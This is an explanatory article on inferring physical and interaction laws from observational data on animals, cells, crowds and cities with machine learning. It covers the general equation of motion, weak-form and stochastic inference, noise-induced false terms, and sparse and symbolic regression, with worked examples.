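# Using machine learning to discover physical laws from observational data in social and biological systems

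## What it means to learn a law from data on living things and societies

Researchers in physics, biology and the social sciences use machine learning to look for equations that describe groups, such as schools of fish, bands of locusts, populations of cells, crowds of pedestrians or the residents of a city. They start from observational data, which are records of a system that nobody manipulated for the study, such as a video of a fish tank or a series of censuses. A program adjusts a flexible mathematical model until the model's output matches the records. The researchers then try to extract a rule from the fitted model, usually one that describes how one individual, species or group changes the motion or growth of another.

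A model can match the records very closely and still have learned the wrong rule. So we should ask of any such study whether the term it found describes how the system works or only reproduces its past behavior. Seventeenth-century astronomy has an example of each.

### Regularity, effective law and mechanism

Johannes Kepler found that every planet travels along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This regularity, a pattern that holds across the observations, was enough to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. But it didn't explain why the orbits are ellipses, and, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), nobody could apply it to anything but predicting orbits.

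In Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation, any two bodies attract each other with a force F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. From this and his laws of motion, Newton derived Kepler's ellipses. He could also work out what would happen if the sun were heavier, or if a large planet passed close to a small one. He showed that Kepler's ellipses are only approximately right, because the planets pull on each other as well as on the sun.

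A mechanism consists of the parts and activities that produce a behaviour, so that changing them changes the behaviour in a predictable way. For example, the sun and planets pulling on one another are a mechanism for the orbits. Philosophers have argued over the exact wording of the definition for thirty years, but this one is close to the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), and that entry explicitly excludes patterns of correlation.

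Requiring a law to identify an underlying mechanism also excludes fundamental laws, since by definition nothing lies beneath them. Newton admitted in the *Principia* that he had not discovered the cause of gravity and added, "I frame no hypotheses". A mechanism explains a particular phenomenon. Gravity explains the orbit, but what explains gravity is a separate question. Similarly, a rule for how a fish turns towards its neighbour may explain the shape of the school without explaining how the fish's eye and brain produce the turn.

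An effective law falls between a regularity and a mechanism. It is an equation that holds for averaged quantities at one scale and does not describe the individual processes underneath. The classic example is the gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. When a balloon is heated, it expands by the amount the law gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the expansion to the molecules, which move faster and hit the skin of the balloon harder. An effective law can therefore be reliable, even when somebody interferes with the system, without describing any molecule. Equations for the density of a crowd or the make-up of a neighbourhood are candidates for this middle category. An effective law of this kind is a legitimate result, but it should not be read as a rule that individual people follow.

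Many regularities in social data have not got even that far. Schweitzer (2018), in *Sociophysics*, cites the time people leave between messages, which follows nearly the same distribution in letters, emails and online chats. Physicists have proposed processes that could generate such regularities, without claiming that these processes describe how people actually interact.

### A general equation of motion

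Most models of moving groups are versions of one equation:

aᵢ = F(xᵢ, vᵢ) + Σⱼ G(xⱼ − xᵢ, vᵢ, vⱼ) + εᵢ

The left side is the acceleration of individual i. Its position xᵢ and velocity vᵢ are the state variables, the measured quantities whose change over time the law is meant to describe. The self term F is what the individual would do alone. The interaction term G is the push or pull from one neighbour j, and Σⱼ adds these up over all the neighbours. The noise εᵢ is everything the other two terms leave out. For a planet, F is zero, G is gravitation and the noise is close to zero.

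For a fish, F might describe its tendency to return to a comfortable swimming speed and to turn away from the tank wall. G would describe its tendency to back away from a neighbour that is too close, approach one that is far away, or turn to match its heading. Spontaneous turns and errors in the video tracking are treated as noise.

A crawling cell has so little momentum compared with the drag on it that modellers usually put its velocity on the left side of the equation instead of its acceleration. F then describes how long the cell keeps moving in one direction, G describes how it sticks to or recoils from cells it touches, and the noise term describes its random changes of course.

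For a pedestrian, the self term mostly represents the wish to reach a destination. The models Schweitzer describes combine a preferred direction and obstacle avoidance with "social forces" between walkers, which are the interaction term. Stopping to look at a phone counts as noise.

The same division applies to quantities other than motion. In the study of residential segregation in US census data, the changing quantity is the number of residents of each group in a neighbourhood, and the interaction term describes how one group's presence affects the other's growth.

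### Equations, networks and fits

A differential equation gives the rate at which something changes as a function of its present state. For example, a fish's speed v might follow dv/dt = (v₀ − v)/τ, where v₀ = 20 cm/s is its preferred speed and τ = 2 seconds is the time it takes to adjust. At 10 cm/s its acceleration is 5 cm/s², so a tenth of a second later it swims at about 10.5 cm/s. Repeating the calculation with each new speed gives the fish's speed over time. Newton's law of gravitation similarly gives a planet's acceleration at each moment, and repeating that calculation traces the elliptical orbit Kepler described.

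A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. With enough weights, a network can approximate almost any smooth relation between inputs and output, so it can stand in for an F or G whose form is unknown. But the rule it learns is spread over thousands or millions of weights, none of which means anything by itself.

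Fitting a model means choosing its adjustable numbers so that its predictions are as close as possible to the data. The program measures the total error, works out which small change to each number would reduce it, makes those changes and repeats the process. Researchers have to decide how to measure the error. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) measured it relative to each body's acceleration, because otherwise the bodies with large accelerations would have dominated the fit.

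A model that is flexible enough can memorise its data, including the errors. Researchers therefore fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest. Lemos and colleagues had 33 years of positions for the sun, the planets and the larger moons. They fitted their model to the first 30 years and tested it on the last three.

The usual score is R squared, the share of the variation in the target that the model's predictions account for. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the average. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. On held-out data the score can be negative. The score also depends heavily on the choice of target. A fish moves only a few millimetres between two frames of video, so predicting that it stays where it is will score close to 1 on position but be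 useless for acceleration.

A high prediction score does not guarantee that a model has learned the underlying law, as Vafa and colleagues showed with planetary orbits. They simulated planets orbiting in millions of solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict each next position. On held-out data its R squared was above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for a short formula that matched its outputs. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsense; one contained a single mass and no distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

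Part of the failure came from how the data were encoded. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. They used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network received. Given a hundred, it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (R squared about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, which is all that Newton's mechanics needs, R squared was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

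The Keplerian network, which had the long memory, made better predictions than the Newtonian one, so anyone choosing between them by prediction error would have rejected the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues could tell the two apart only because they knew in advance to look for ellipses and forces, and no one has comparable knowledge of what to look for in a shoal of fish.

### The promise, and where it started

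Traditionally, modellers of crowds and flocks choose the form of the interaction first. They might assume that neighbours repel each other at short range and attract at long range, then tune the constants and check whether the simulated group resembles a real one. Schweitzer remarks that one such model, of how children acquire language, rests on an assumed process that its builders did not justify. With machine learning, modellers may not have to choose the form in advance. A flexible enough model might find the true rule even if it depends on distance, angle and speed in a combination too complicated to guess.

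*Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) made this look feasible. Programs for finding numerical laws had existed since the late 1970s, but the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) dates the birth of a new field to this paper. Schmidt and Lipson filmed carts on an air track, a pendulum, and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), which moves chaotically at high energy. They ran symbolic regression on the tracked motion, a search over formulas as well as the numbers in them. The program began with random combinations of arithmetic operations, sines, cosines and measured variables, kept the ones that fitted better, and recombined and altered those.

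They were after conserved quantities, such as energy, and these have a snag. There are endless formulas that stay constant for no interesting reason: sin²x + cos²x is always 1. Their answer was to demand that a law predict how the variables change relative to each other. If some f(x, y) stays constant during the motion, then

dx/dy = −(∂f/∂y) / (∂f/∂x)

and the program can compare the right-hand side, from the formula, with the left, from the data. For a pendulum bob on a circle, f = x² + y² and the ratio is −y/x. For the trivial identity both derivatives are zero and there is no prediction to compare.

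The program returned about ten equations of different lengths, scored on withheld data, and Schmidt and Lipson picked one by eye. For the double pendulum, accuracy jumped suddenly at the length of the correct equation, which described the pendulum's total energy. The search took 30 hours on 32 processor cores. They concluded by recommending the approach to fields, from systems biology to cosmology, that have plenty of data but little theory.

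Their results also show how much the researcher's choices affect what the program finds. Given only positions, it found the equation of a circle. When velocities were added it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found equations of motion. Given data from only the chaotic swings of the double pendulum, it arrived at the conservation of angular momentum, which is only a good approximation at high speed. It found the exact law when the data included both chaotic and gentle swings.

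Schmidt and Lipson claimed to have used no prior knowledge of physics, and this drew an objection. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, looked at the published criterion for systems with more than two variables. It replaces the two partial derivatives above with

δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy) and δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx).

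The first equals the second multiplied by dx/dy, so their ratio is dx/dy for any f, and every formula gets the same perfect score. They reasoned that the program must have used something else, and that the most likely candidate has the equations of classical mechanics built into it. *Science* rejected their comment, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal to its 2009 version.

The algebra is hard to dispute, but what the program computed is a guess. In any case, the claim of no prior knowledge could not have held. Lemos and colleagues say that nobody can discover a theory without imposing some assumptions, and they list theirs. Their model is the general equation above with no self term and with a neural network for G. They assumed that position and orientation in space make no difference, and that Newton's second and third laws of motion hold. The network then had to find the force and, for each body,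 one unknown number that serves as its mass. Symbolic regression on the fitted network gave Newton's formula for gravitation, and refitting the masses with that formula gave nearly correct values.

### Why fish and cities are harder than planets

Most of what helped researchers learn a law from solar system data is missing for living things and societies. Lemos and colleagues knew that they had succeeded because they could compare their formula with Newton's. Nobody knows the true formula for how a shoal of fish or street traffic moves, and a short one may not exist. Aghayeva (2026), in *On the Role of Theory in Biology*, asks whether biology can be as compressible as physics and leaves the question open.

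A single number, mass, accounted for every difference between Jupiter and a small moon. Individual animals and people may respond in entirely different ways. Schweitzer stresses that they also adapt, learning from experience and changing the system as they go. A rule fitted to one year's data may therefore no longer hold the next year.

Lemos and colleagues built Newton's third law into their network by having it compute a single force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies and give the other body the exact opposite. Influence among animals and people need not be mutual. For example, a fish at the back of a school can follow one at the front that doesn't see it. Building this symmetry into a model of their behaviour may therefore introduce a false assumption, but leaving it out means the model has to learn more from the same data.

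Gravity acts on a planet directly, but pedestrians influence one another through perception and decision. A walker's response depends on what they see, how quickly they react, whom they choose to avoid and what counts as polite. Even the sum in the general equation is a hypothesis here, because it assumes that each neighbour contributes separately. Schweitzer notes the same weakness in network models of society, which break every interaction into pairs and are of limited use where people act in larger groups.

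A pendulum experiment can also be repeated under different conditions. Schmidt and Lipson needed data from both violent and gentle motion to find the right law, and they could produce both. A city's history can't be rerun, and its records cover only the conditions it went through.

### The order of the work

A study that takes these difficulties seriously goes roughly like this:

1. Prepare the data. Choose the state variables, and turn raw tracks or counts into positions, velocities and rates of change.
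2. Choose a form of model, which may be a sum of terms from a prepared list, a search over formulas, or a neural network in the place of F or G.
3. Fit it, and find out whether the data could single out one interaction term at all.
4. Judge the fit on held-out data, against simple rivals such as "nothing changes".
5. Read the learned interaction term, for instance by plotting G against distance and direction.
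6. Check that reading against hypotheses: work out which other rules would have left the same trace, and run the whole method on simulated data whose true rule is known.
7. Intervene. Change something in the real system and see whether it responds as the term predicts, as experimenters have done with locusts. With a city this is seldom possible.

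## Choosing what to measure and preparing the data

Mistakes in choosing the state variables or preparing the data can produce an interaction term between animals that ignore each other.

### Individuals or averages

The general equation of motion follows each individual separately. The alternative is coarse-graining, which replaces many individuals by a few averaged fields, such as the density ρ and the mean velocity u of a crowd at each place and time. The law then takes the form of a partial differential equation, which gives a field's rate of change at a point from its value and slopes there. For people walking along a corridor with no side doors, one such equation follows from counting heads:

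∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρu)/∂x

The density rises wherever more people walk in than walk out. The equation is exact, but it can't predict the density without the walking speed u. Modellers therefore add a closure, a relation that expresses the missing quantity in terms of the ones they track. They might assume that walking speed depends only on density, u = U(ρ), and learn the function U from data.

This works only if the density varies slowly in space and time. Suppose a crowd has an average of two people per square metre, standing at random. A one-metre square holds 2 people give or take 1.4, so its density is mostly noise. A five-metre square holds 50 give or take 7, which is much less noisy, but it averages away any stop-and-go wave shorter than five metres. The density therefore has to stay nearly constant over an area that holds many people. It also has to change more slowly than people adjust their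 pace. Otherwise the same density will occur with different speeds, depending on what happened a moment earlier, and there is no function U to find. A flock of eight pigeons is too small to have a useful density, so anyone studying one has to track each bird individually.

Researchers can test whether the present values of their variables are enough to predict future ones. They fit one model to the present values alone and another to both present and earlier values, then compare the two on held-out data. If the earlier values improve the predictions a lot, the present values are missing relevant information. For a fish, adding the previous position to the current one helps greatly because the difference between them gives the velocity. Once velocity is included as a variable, older positions should add little. If they still help, the fish may be reacting with a delay or to something nobody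 recorded. Older positions may also help because several noisy measurements locate a fish more accurately than one does. Running the same test on simulated fish with the same measurement error shows how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

### When no variable is obvious

In a network of neurons, physical position may have little to do with which cells behave alike. In *Learning emergent partial differential equations in a learned emergent space*, Kemeth, Bertalan and colleagues (2022) instead computed coordinates from the data using diffusion maps, a method that compares whole time series and arranges them so that similar ones lie close together. Each series' position in this arrangement then serves as its place in an artificial space.

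They first tested the method on data whose original arrangement they knew. They simulated a chaotic wave pattern at 256 points around a ring, then removed the locations and shuffled the records. The diffusion map arranged the records in a circle that matched the original ring, apart from a shift in the starting point. A neural network then learned to predict the rate of change at each point from the local value and its first three derivatives along the circle, and its continuation of the pattern closely matched the simulation.

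Next they simulated 512 oscillators, each with its own natural frequency and coupled equally to all the others. The oscillators had no spatial arrangement to recover, but the method still found a coordinate, and an equation in that coordinate reproduced the group's rhythm. In the learned equation, an oscillator responds only to its neighbours along that coordinate, whereas in the simulation every oscillator acted on every other. Someone who read the equation as a mechanism would get the interactions wrong, and Kemeth and colleagues warn that "the learned operators are not themselves the true physics". The equation works because the oscillators settle into a few joint patterns, so an oscillator's neighbours carry enough information about all the rest.

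A learned coordinate is therefore best treated as a suggestion of what to measure. Researchers can look for a measurable property that varies along it, such as natural frequency, and use that as the variable instead.

### Why rates of change are hard to measure

A camera records positions, but the equation of motion needs accelerations. The usual estimate, which Brückner, Ronceray and Broedersz (2020), in *Inferring the dynamics of underdamped stochastic systems*, take as their starting point, uses three positions separated by a time step Δt:

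a(t) ≈ [x(t + Δt) − 2x(t) + x(t − Δt)] / Δt²

Suppose each position has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. The three errors have weights of 1, −2 and 1, so the variance of their weighted sum is (1 + 4 + 1)σ² = 6σ², and the acceleration has an error of √6·σ/Δt². With an error of 1 mm and steps of 0.1 s, that is 2.45 × 1 / 0.01, or about 245 mm/s². The fish in the earlier example accelerated at only 50 mm/s² as it sped up from 10 cm/s. Using a faster camera to halve the time step would quadruple the error.

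These errors can also look like friction. If the tracker places a fish too far forward in one frame, the calculated speed up to that frame is too high and the acceleration at that frame is too low. Over a whole record, this makes high speeds coincide with low accelerations, as friction would. If the fish's true velocity varies by about 50 mm/s, a straight-line fit of acceleration against velocity will include a false friction of about 1.1 per second. The real friction in the earlier example, where the fish took 2 seconds to adjust its speed, was 0.5 per second.

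The same error can look like an interaction between fish. A fish that the tracker places too close to its neighbour will seem to accelerate away from it, and one placed too far away will seem to accelerate towards it. This resembles short-range repulsion and long-range attraction, the rule that modellers expect to find. With the same camera, and gaps between fish that vary by 10 mm, a fish 10 mm closer than average would falsely appear to accelerate away from its neighbour at about 20 mm/s².

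### Smoothing and the weak form

The simplest remedy is to fit a smooth curve through several positions and differentiate it. Fitting a parabola to 11 successive frames, for instance, cuts the error in acceleration from 245 to about 7 mm/s². But those frames span a full second, so a turn that lasts 0.3 seconds will appear about half as strong and three times as long as it was. Smoothing also lets later positions affect the estimates for earlier times, which can make a prediction test too easy.

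Interpolation fills in values between measurements. In *Learning interpretable dynamics of stochastic complex systems from experimental data*, Gao, Barzel and Yan (2024) started with GPS positions for homing pigeons every 0.2 seconds and used splines, which are smooth curves through the recorded points, to fill in positions every 0.01 seconds. So nineteen in every twenty of their data points, and the accelerations between GPS readings, came from the splines. The equation they learned resembles the Vicsek model, a standard model of flocking in which birds align with their neighbours, and they present it as evidence that the model describes real flocks. Refitting at the original 0.2 seconds would show how much of the learned equation depends on the splines. The same question arises for studies that interpolate between censuses, where the gaps are ten years.

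The weak form avoids differentiating the data. Take an equation dx/dt = F(x), and choose a test function φ(t), a smooth hump that is zero outside a window from a to b, such as (t − a)²(b − t)². Multiply both sides of the equation by φ and integrate over the window. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from x to φ:

−∫ φ′(t) x(t) dt = ∫ φ(t) F(x(t)) dt

The formula for φ gives φ′ exactly. The left side is now a weighted sum of measured positions, in which independent errors partly cancel. Each window gives one equation, and sliding the window along the record gives enough equations to solve for the coefficients in F. For accelerations, a second integration by parts puts φ″ on the left.

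*Weak SINDy* (Messenger and Bortz, 2020) combined this with sparse regression, which builds an equation from a few terms picked from a prepared list, and improved on the standard version by orders of magnitude. According to *Fourier Weak SINDy* (2026), the standard version's coefficients become highly inaccurate even when the signal is well above the noise.

But the weak form also has drawbacks. Kreider, Harlim and Huang (2026), in *Learning dynamical systems from noisy data with Weak-form Kernel Ridge Regression*, show that it acts as a filter, much as smoothing does. The noise that gets through is proportional to the number of test functions, whatever their shape. Using fewer test functions lets less noise through but also loses the fast parts of the motion. The best width, spacing and steepness for the test functions can differ between datasets and noise levels, and Kreider and colleagues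 give no systematic rule for choosing them. *WGFINNs* (2026) compares the weak and direct forms on simulated data. The weak form became exact as the noise vanished, while the direct form kept an error from its finite time step. With noise, the weak form's estimates were more scattered because they used fewer of the samples.

Messenger and Bortz also point out a bias that integration doesn't remove. If F contains a squared term, the average of (x + error)² is x² + σ², where σ² is the variance of the error. The excess is always positive, so it doesn't cancel when averaged over a window. The bias is largest for steep nonlinear terms, such as a strong repulsion at very short distances.

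### Noise that belongs to the system

Fish and cells change direction for reasons that cameras don't record. These changes appear as noise in the data, but they are real movement rather than measurement error, so smoothing them away would remove part of the behaviour. Stochastic inference keeps the noise and estimates it together with the drift, the part of the motion that depends on the state.

Frishman and Ronceray (2018), in *Learning force fields from stochastic trajectories*, did this for systems without inertia. Over one time step, the position changes by

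Δx = F(x)Δt + √(2DΔt)·ξ

where F is the drift, D measures the strength of the noise and ξ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Imagine a cell that drifts at 10 µm per hour with D = 100 µm² per hour. In six minutes it drifts 1 µm, while the noise moves it by about 4.5 µm. A single step therefore says almost nothing about the drift. But the noise in a step doesn't depend on where the cell was when the step began. If researchers regress Δx/Δt on functions of x, the noise averages out over many steps and the drift remains. The average of (Δx)²/(2Δt) gives D.

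The error in the estimated drift depends on the total recording time τ. For a constant drift in d dimensions, the squared relative error is 2dD/(τF²). On a flat dish, the imaginary cell would need 400 hours of tracks to reduce the error to 10%. The time step does not appear in the formula, so filming more often over the same period doesn't help. More generally, Frishman and Ronceray calculate how much information a track contains about the drift, which has to exceed the number of coefficients. In one simulated example with six coefficients, their formula predicted a squared relative error of 0.16, and the actual error was 0.15.

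They can also separate the two kinds of noise. A real jolt moves the cell, and it stays moved. A measurement error shifts one recorded position, and the next step appears to undo it, so successive steps become negatively correlated. For two successive steps Δx₁ and Δx₂, they estimate the noise strength as

D ≈ (Δx₁ + Δx₂)²/(4Δt) + Δx₁Δx₂/(2Δt)

On average, measurement error adds σ²/(2Δt) to the first term and subtracts the same amount from the second.

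Another false term can appear if the noise strength D varies from place to place. The fitted drift then equals the force plus the gradient of D, so cells that only jitter more on one side of a dish can seem to be pushed towards that side. To find the force, researchers have to estimate how D varies and subtract its gradient.

Animals with momentum are harder to model because researchers must estimate both velocity and acceleration from the same positions. Brückner and colleagues found that the obvious method, regressing estimated acceleration on estimated velocity, gives only two-thirds of the true friction. This happens even with perfect measurements and extremely short time steps, because the same random kicks affect both estimates. Their method, underdamped Langevin inference, calculates this bias and subtracts it.

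To deal with measurement error, they calculate the velocity from the frames before and after the current one, [x(t + Δt) − x(t − Δt)]/(2Δt), and estimate the position by averaging the positions in all three frames. The errors in these two estimates are uncorrelated with the error in the acceleration, which removes the main source of the false friction and repulsion described above. With these corrections, they inferred an equation of motion from the track of a single breast cancer cell, recorded every ten minutes.

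The method fails once the measurement error is as large as the distance moved in one time step. A fish swimming at 10 cm/s moves 10 mm between frames at 10 frames per second, so an error of 1 mm is acceptable, but at 100 frames per second it moves only 1 mm and the same error is too large. Low (2026), in *Comment on "Inferring the Dynamics of Underdamped Stochastic Systems"*, adds that the condition must hold in every direction. People in a corridor move little sideways, so an error that is harmless for their forward motion can ruin an estimate of how they avoid each other. Low also corrected several mistakes in the published derivation, including the size of the neglected terms, but the mistakes did not affect the numerical results.

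### Faults in the record and the false terms they create

Long intervals between measurements distort the self term. The simplest fit assumes that the drift at the start of a step lasts for the whole step. If a fish adjusts its speed over 2 seconds and the camera records it every 2 seconds, the fitted rate of adjustment is 0.32 per second instead of the true 0.5. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (Gerardos, 2025) averages the drift at the start and end of each step, which gives 0.46 in this example. Long intervals can also create false interactions. If B copies A and C copies B within one interval, C will appear to respond directly to A.

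Shorter intervals are not always possible. In fluorescence microscopy, the dye fades under the light, so biologists often have to film less frequently to film for longer. Shorter intervals also amplify measurement error. In *Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics*, Gerardos and Ronceray (2025) show that long intervals and measurement error can each lead a program to choose the wrong terms as well as the wrong coefficients. They have a correction for each problem, but none that works when both the interval and the error are large.

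Tracking programs sometimes swap the labels of two animals when their paths cross. If two fish are 20 mm apart and the program swaps their labels between frames 0.1 s apart, each fish seems to leap to the other's position. The calculated acceleration is 2,000 mm/s² towards the neighbour in that frame and again in the next, because the two have changed places. A few such swaps can produce a strong false attraction at short range.

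The effects of missing variables often look like social behaviour. Two fish that swim to the same patch of food seem to attract each other if nobody recorded the food. Pedestrians who all stop at a red light seem to be copying one another. Leaving out an individual has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues removed pigeons with outlying data, but the remaining birds may have been reacting to the ones removed. Frishman and Ronceray show that when some variables are hidden, their method gives the force averaged over those variables. This average can be a good effective law, but only while the hidden variables keep behaving as they did during the recording.

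Researchers can sometimes eliminate an unmeasured variable mathematically. *Robust learning from noisy, incomplete, high-dimensional experimental data* (2021) uses a weak form of the governing equation to eliminate the pressure of a fluid, which could not be measured. This method requires knowing how the hidden variable enters the equation, and researchers who study fish or crowds rarely know that.

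Differences between individuals can also be mistaken for interaction. Suppose some fish prefer to swim at 10 cm/s and others at 20 cm/s, and the two kinds swim in separate groups. A model that assumes every fish prefers 15 cm/s cannot explain why the fast fish don't slow down. Because their neighbours are also fast, adding a tendency to match neighbours' speed improves the model's fit, even if no fish responds to any other.

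To avoid this, *Learning anisotropic interaction rules from individual trajectories in a heterogeneous cellular population* (Messenger, Wheeler and colleagues, 2022) learns a separate rule for each cell and then sorts the cells into classes. *Inverse modeling unveils governing law of mechano-chemical dynamics of epithelial migration* (2025) also fits cells one at a time, and finds different rules of migration within a sheet of epithelial cells, the kind that line organs. But each rule then has to be learned from one individual's track. Frishman and Ronceray, by contrast, treated 25 simulated particles as identical and recovered the force between them from only 25 frames. A reasonable compromise is to fit all individuals together first, then fit them separately and check whether their rules differ by more than the expected error.

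## Searching for an equation: sparse and symbolic regression

Once researchers have the state variables and their rates of change, they can look for an equation that connects them. In sparse regression, a program picks the terms from a prepared list, and in symbolic regression, it also constructs them. Both methods produce a formula short enough to read, which people can easily mistake for a mechanism.

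### Sparse regression step by step

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced the best-known version, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). It assumes only that a few terms account for the motion. The procedure is short:

1. Make a table with one row per observation and one column per candidate term, such as x, y, x² and xy.
2. Find the coefficients that best reproduce the measured rate of change as a weighted sum of the columns. This is ordinary least squares.
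3. Delete every term whose coefficient is smaller than a chosen threshold.
4. Refit with the remaining terms, and repeat until no more drop out.

Suppose hares in six valleys follow the equation dx/dt = x − 0.5xy, where x is thousands of hares, y is hundreds of lynx and time is in years. This is the prey half of the Lotka–Volterra model, the standard textbook predator–prey model. The self term x describes hares multiplying on their own, and the interaction term −0.5xy describes lynx eating them. A biologist who doesn't know the equation might also consider an x² term, which would describe hares crowding each other out if its coefficient were negative. The measured rates below contain errors of 0.1 or 0.2.

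| Hares x | Lynx y | x² | xy | Measured dx/dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | −1.7 |

Least squares gives dx/dt = 1.14x − 0.04x² − 0.52xy. Removing terms with coefficients smaller than 0.2 in magnitude eliminates the crowding term, −0.04x². Refitting then gives dx/dt = 1.03x − 0.52xy, which is close to the true equation. A separate regression on dy/dt would give the equation for the lynx.

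Which terms the threshold deletes depends on the units. If the biologist had counted lynx singly instead of in hundreds, the predation coefficient would have been 0.0052, and the same threshold would have deleted it. Rescaling the columns to a similar size before step 3 avoids this.

Real studies use longer lists of candidate terms. *Data driven model discovery and interpretation for CAR T-cell killing* applies SINDy to another kind of predator and prey, engineered immune cells and the cancer cells they kill. Its list contains all nine polynomial terms in the two populations up to the third degree. The same rule would give 119 terms for seven variables.

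### How the wrong term survives

Now suppose that lynx gather where hares are plentiful. The hares number 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 as before, but the lynx number 0.95, 1.05, 1.95, 2.05, 2.95 and 3.05. Since y is almost equal to x, the column xy is almost a copy of the column x². The correlation between the two columns is 0.9995, compared with 0.60 in the table above.

The true equation is the same, and so is the size of the errors. Say the measured rates are 0.625, 0.575, 0.15, −0.15, −1.625 and −1.475. Least squares gives 1.10x − 0.40x² − 0.14xy. The threshold now deletes predation, and refitting gives

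dx/dt = 1.10x − 0.54x²

The equation no longer includes lynx, yet it fits slightly better than the correct pair of terms, with a typical error of 0.103 instead of 0.111. If the same errors had been assigned to the valleys in the order of the first table, the program would have kept all three terms, 1.10x + 0.32x² − 0.86xy, and the positive x² term would have suggested that crowding increases hare population growth.

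The data determine the sum of the two coefficients quite well, but barely constrain how it is divided between them. With errors of this size, the predation coefficient is uncertain by about 0.46, twenty times as much as before. Testing the false equation on held-out valleys of the same kind would hardly expose the mistake. Removing the lynx would expose it, because the false equation predicts that the hares would then level off at about 2,000 per valley, while the true one predicts that they would multiply 2.7-fold every year.

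Near-copies can also come from the method itself. In *Learning Interactions in Reaction Diffusion Equations by Neural Networks*, Chen, Brunel and colleagues (2023) let their program build fractions because biological responses often level off. The program could then produce u²/(u + ε) and uv/(v + ε) as well as u, and all three are nearly equal when ε is tiny. The team avoided this problem by restricting the interaction to a product of two functions, one of them linear. This makes the answer unique, but only if the cells' interaction has that form.

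### Tests on biological data

Prokop and Gelens (2024), in *From biological data to oscillator models using SINDy*, applied the method directly to biological oscillations and found that it struggled, which they attribute to coarse sampling, noise, too many variables and too little prior knowledge for choosing the candidates. Existing extensions of SINDy also failed on oscillations that combine fast and slow changes. They wrote a step-by-step guide to dealing with these problems and used it to obtain new models of the oscillations that occur when yeast breaks down sugar.

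Systems that mix fast and slow changes pose a problem similar to the one with the lynx. When an enzyme binds its target quickly and converts it slowly, the amount of bound enzyme soon depends only on the amount of target, so the columns for the two variables become hard to tell apart. *Data-driven identification of biological systems using multi-scale analysis* (2025) examines such a reaction and reports that noise makes the problem worse, even for the weak-form version of SINDy.

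A narrow range of conditions has a similar effect. *Enhancing generalizability of model discovery across parameter space with multi-experiment equation learning* (2026) uses a simulated population that grows towards a resting density of 0.5. Runs starting at 0.25 contained less information than runs starting at 0.05 because they covered less of the growth. A run starting at 0.5 would have shown only the resting density.

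SINDy sometimes fails even on noise-free data. In *Data-driven model discovery and model selection for noisy biological systems* (2025), it returned wrong terms for the repressilator, a ring of three genes that each suppress the next.

A common reason for wrong terms is that the right one isn't on the list. A lynx can eat only so many hares, so predation may follow xy/(1 + x), which no sum of a few simple products can match over a wide range. Multiplying dx/dt = xy/(1 + x) by its denominator and rearranging gives dx/dt = xy − x·(dx/dt), which contains only products. But the noisy rate of change now appears on both sides, and early versions of this approach were very sensitive to noise. *SINDy-PI* (2020) improved on them. For the hardest equation in a seven-variable model of yeast, it needed about a twelfth as much data as its predecessor.

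### An equation for a pigeon flock

Gao and colleagues, whose interpolated GPS data came up earlier, provide a rare case of sparse regression on real animals. They first trained separate neural networks for a pigeon's own propulsion, for cohesion (keeping a comfortable distance) and for alignment (matching velocities). Then they looked for short formulas that matched the networks. For two birds a distance r apart, in rescaled units, the strengths were

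alignment: a₁(e^(−r/3) + a₂) + a₃

cohesion: c₁[(r/2 − 1)³/(r/2 + 1)⁶ + c₂] + c₃

where the a's and c's are fitted constants. They learned these from one flight of seven or eight birds and compared the resulting motion with all four flights.

Multiplying out the alignment formula leaves a constant term, a₁a₂ + a₃. Unless a₁a₂ and a₃ cancel, the formula implies that pigeons align with each other at any distance, which can't be right for birds that have lost sight of one another. The cohesion fraction changes sign at r = 2. If c₁ is positive and the added constants are ignored, close neighbours repel each other and distant ones attract. Position errors alone can produce the same pattern.

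The larger problem is that the model could express only two interactions, cohesion and alignment. If the pigeons had been following a leader, or all steering for home, the networks would still have had to fit that behavior as cohesion and alignment. So the fit estimates how strong these two tendencies would be if pigeons had them, but it is weak evidence that they do. Refitting with one network removed, and then with a different kind of interaction in its place, would be a better test.

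### Formulas as trees

Symbolic regression does not use the fixed list. The program stores each formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the tips and operations at the branching points. For example, m/d^β has division at the top, with m on one branch and a power on the other, and the power branches into d and β. The formula's length is its number of nodes, which is five in this case.

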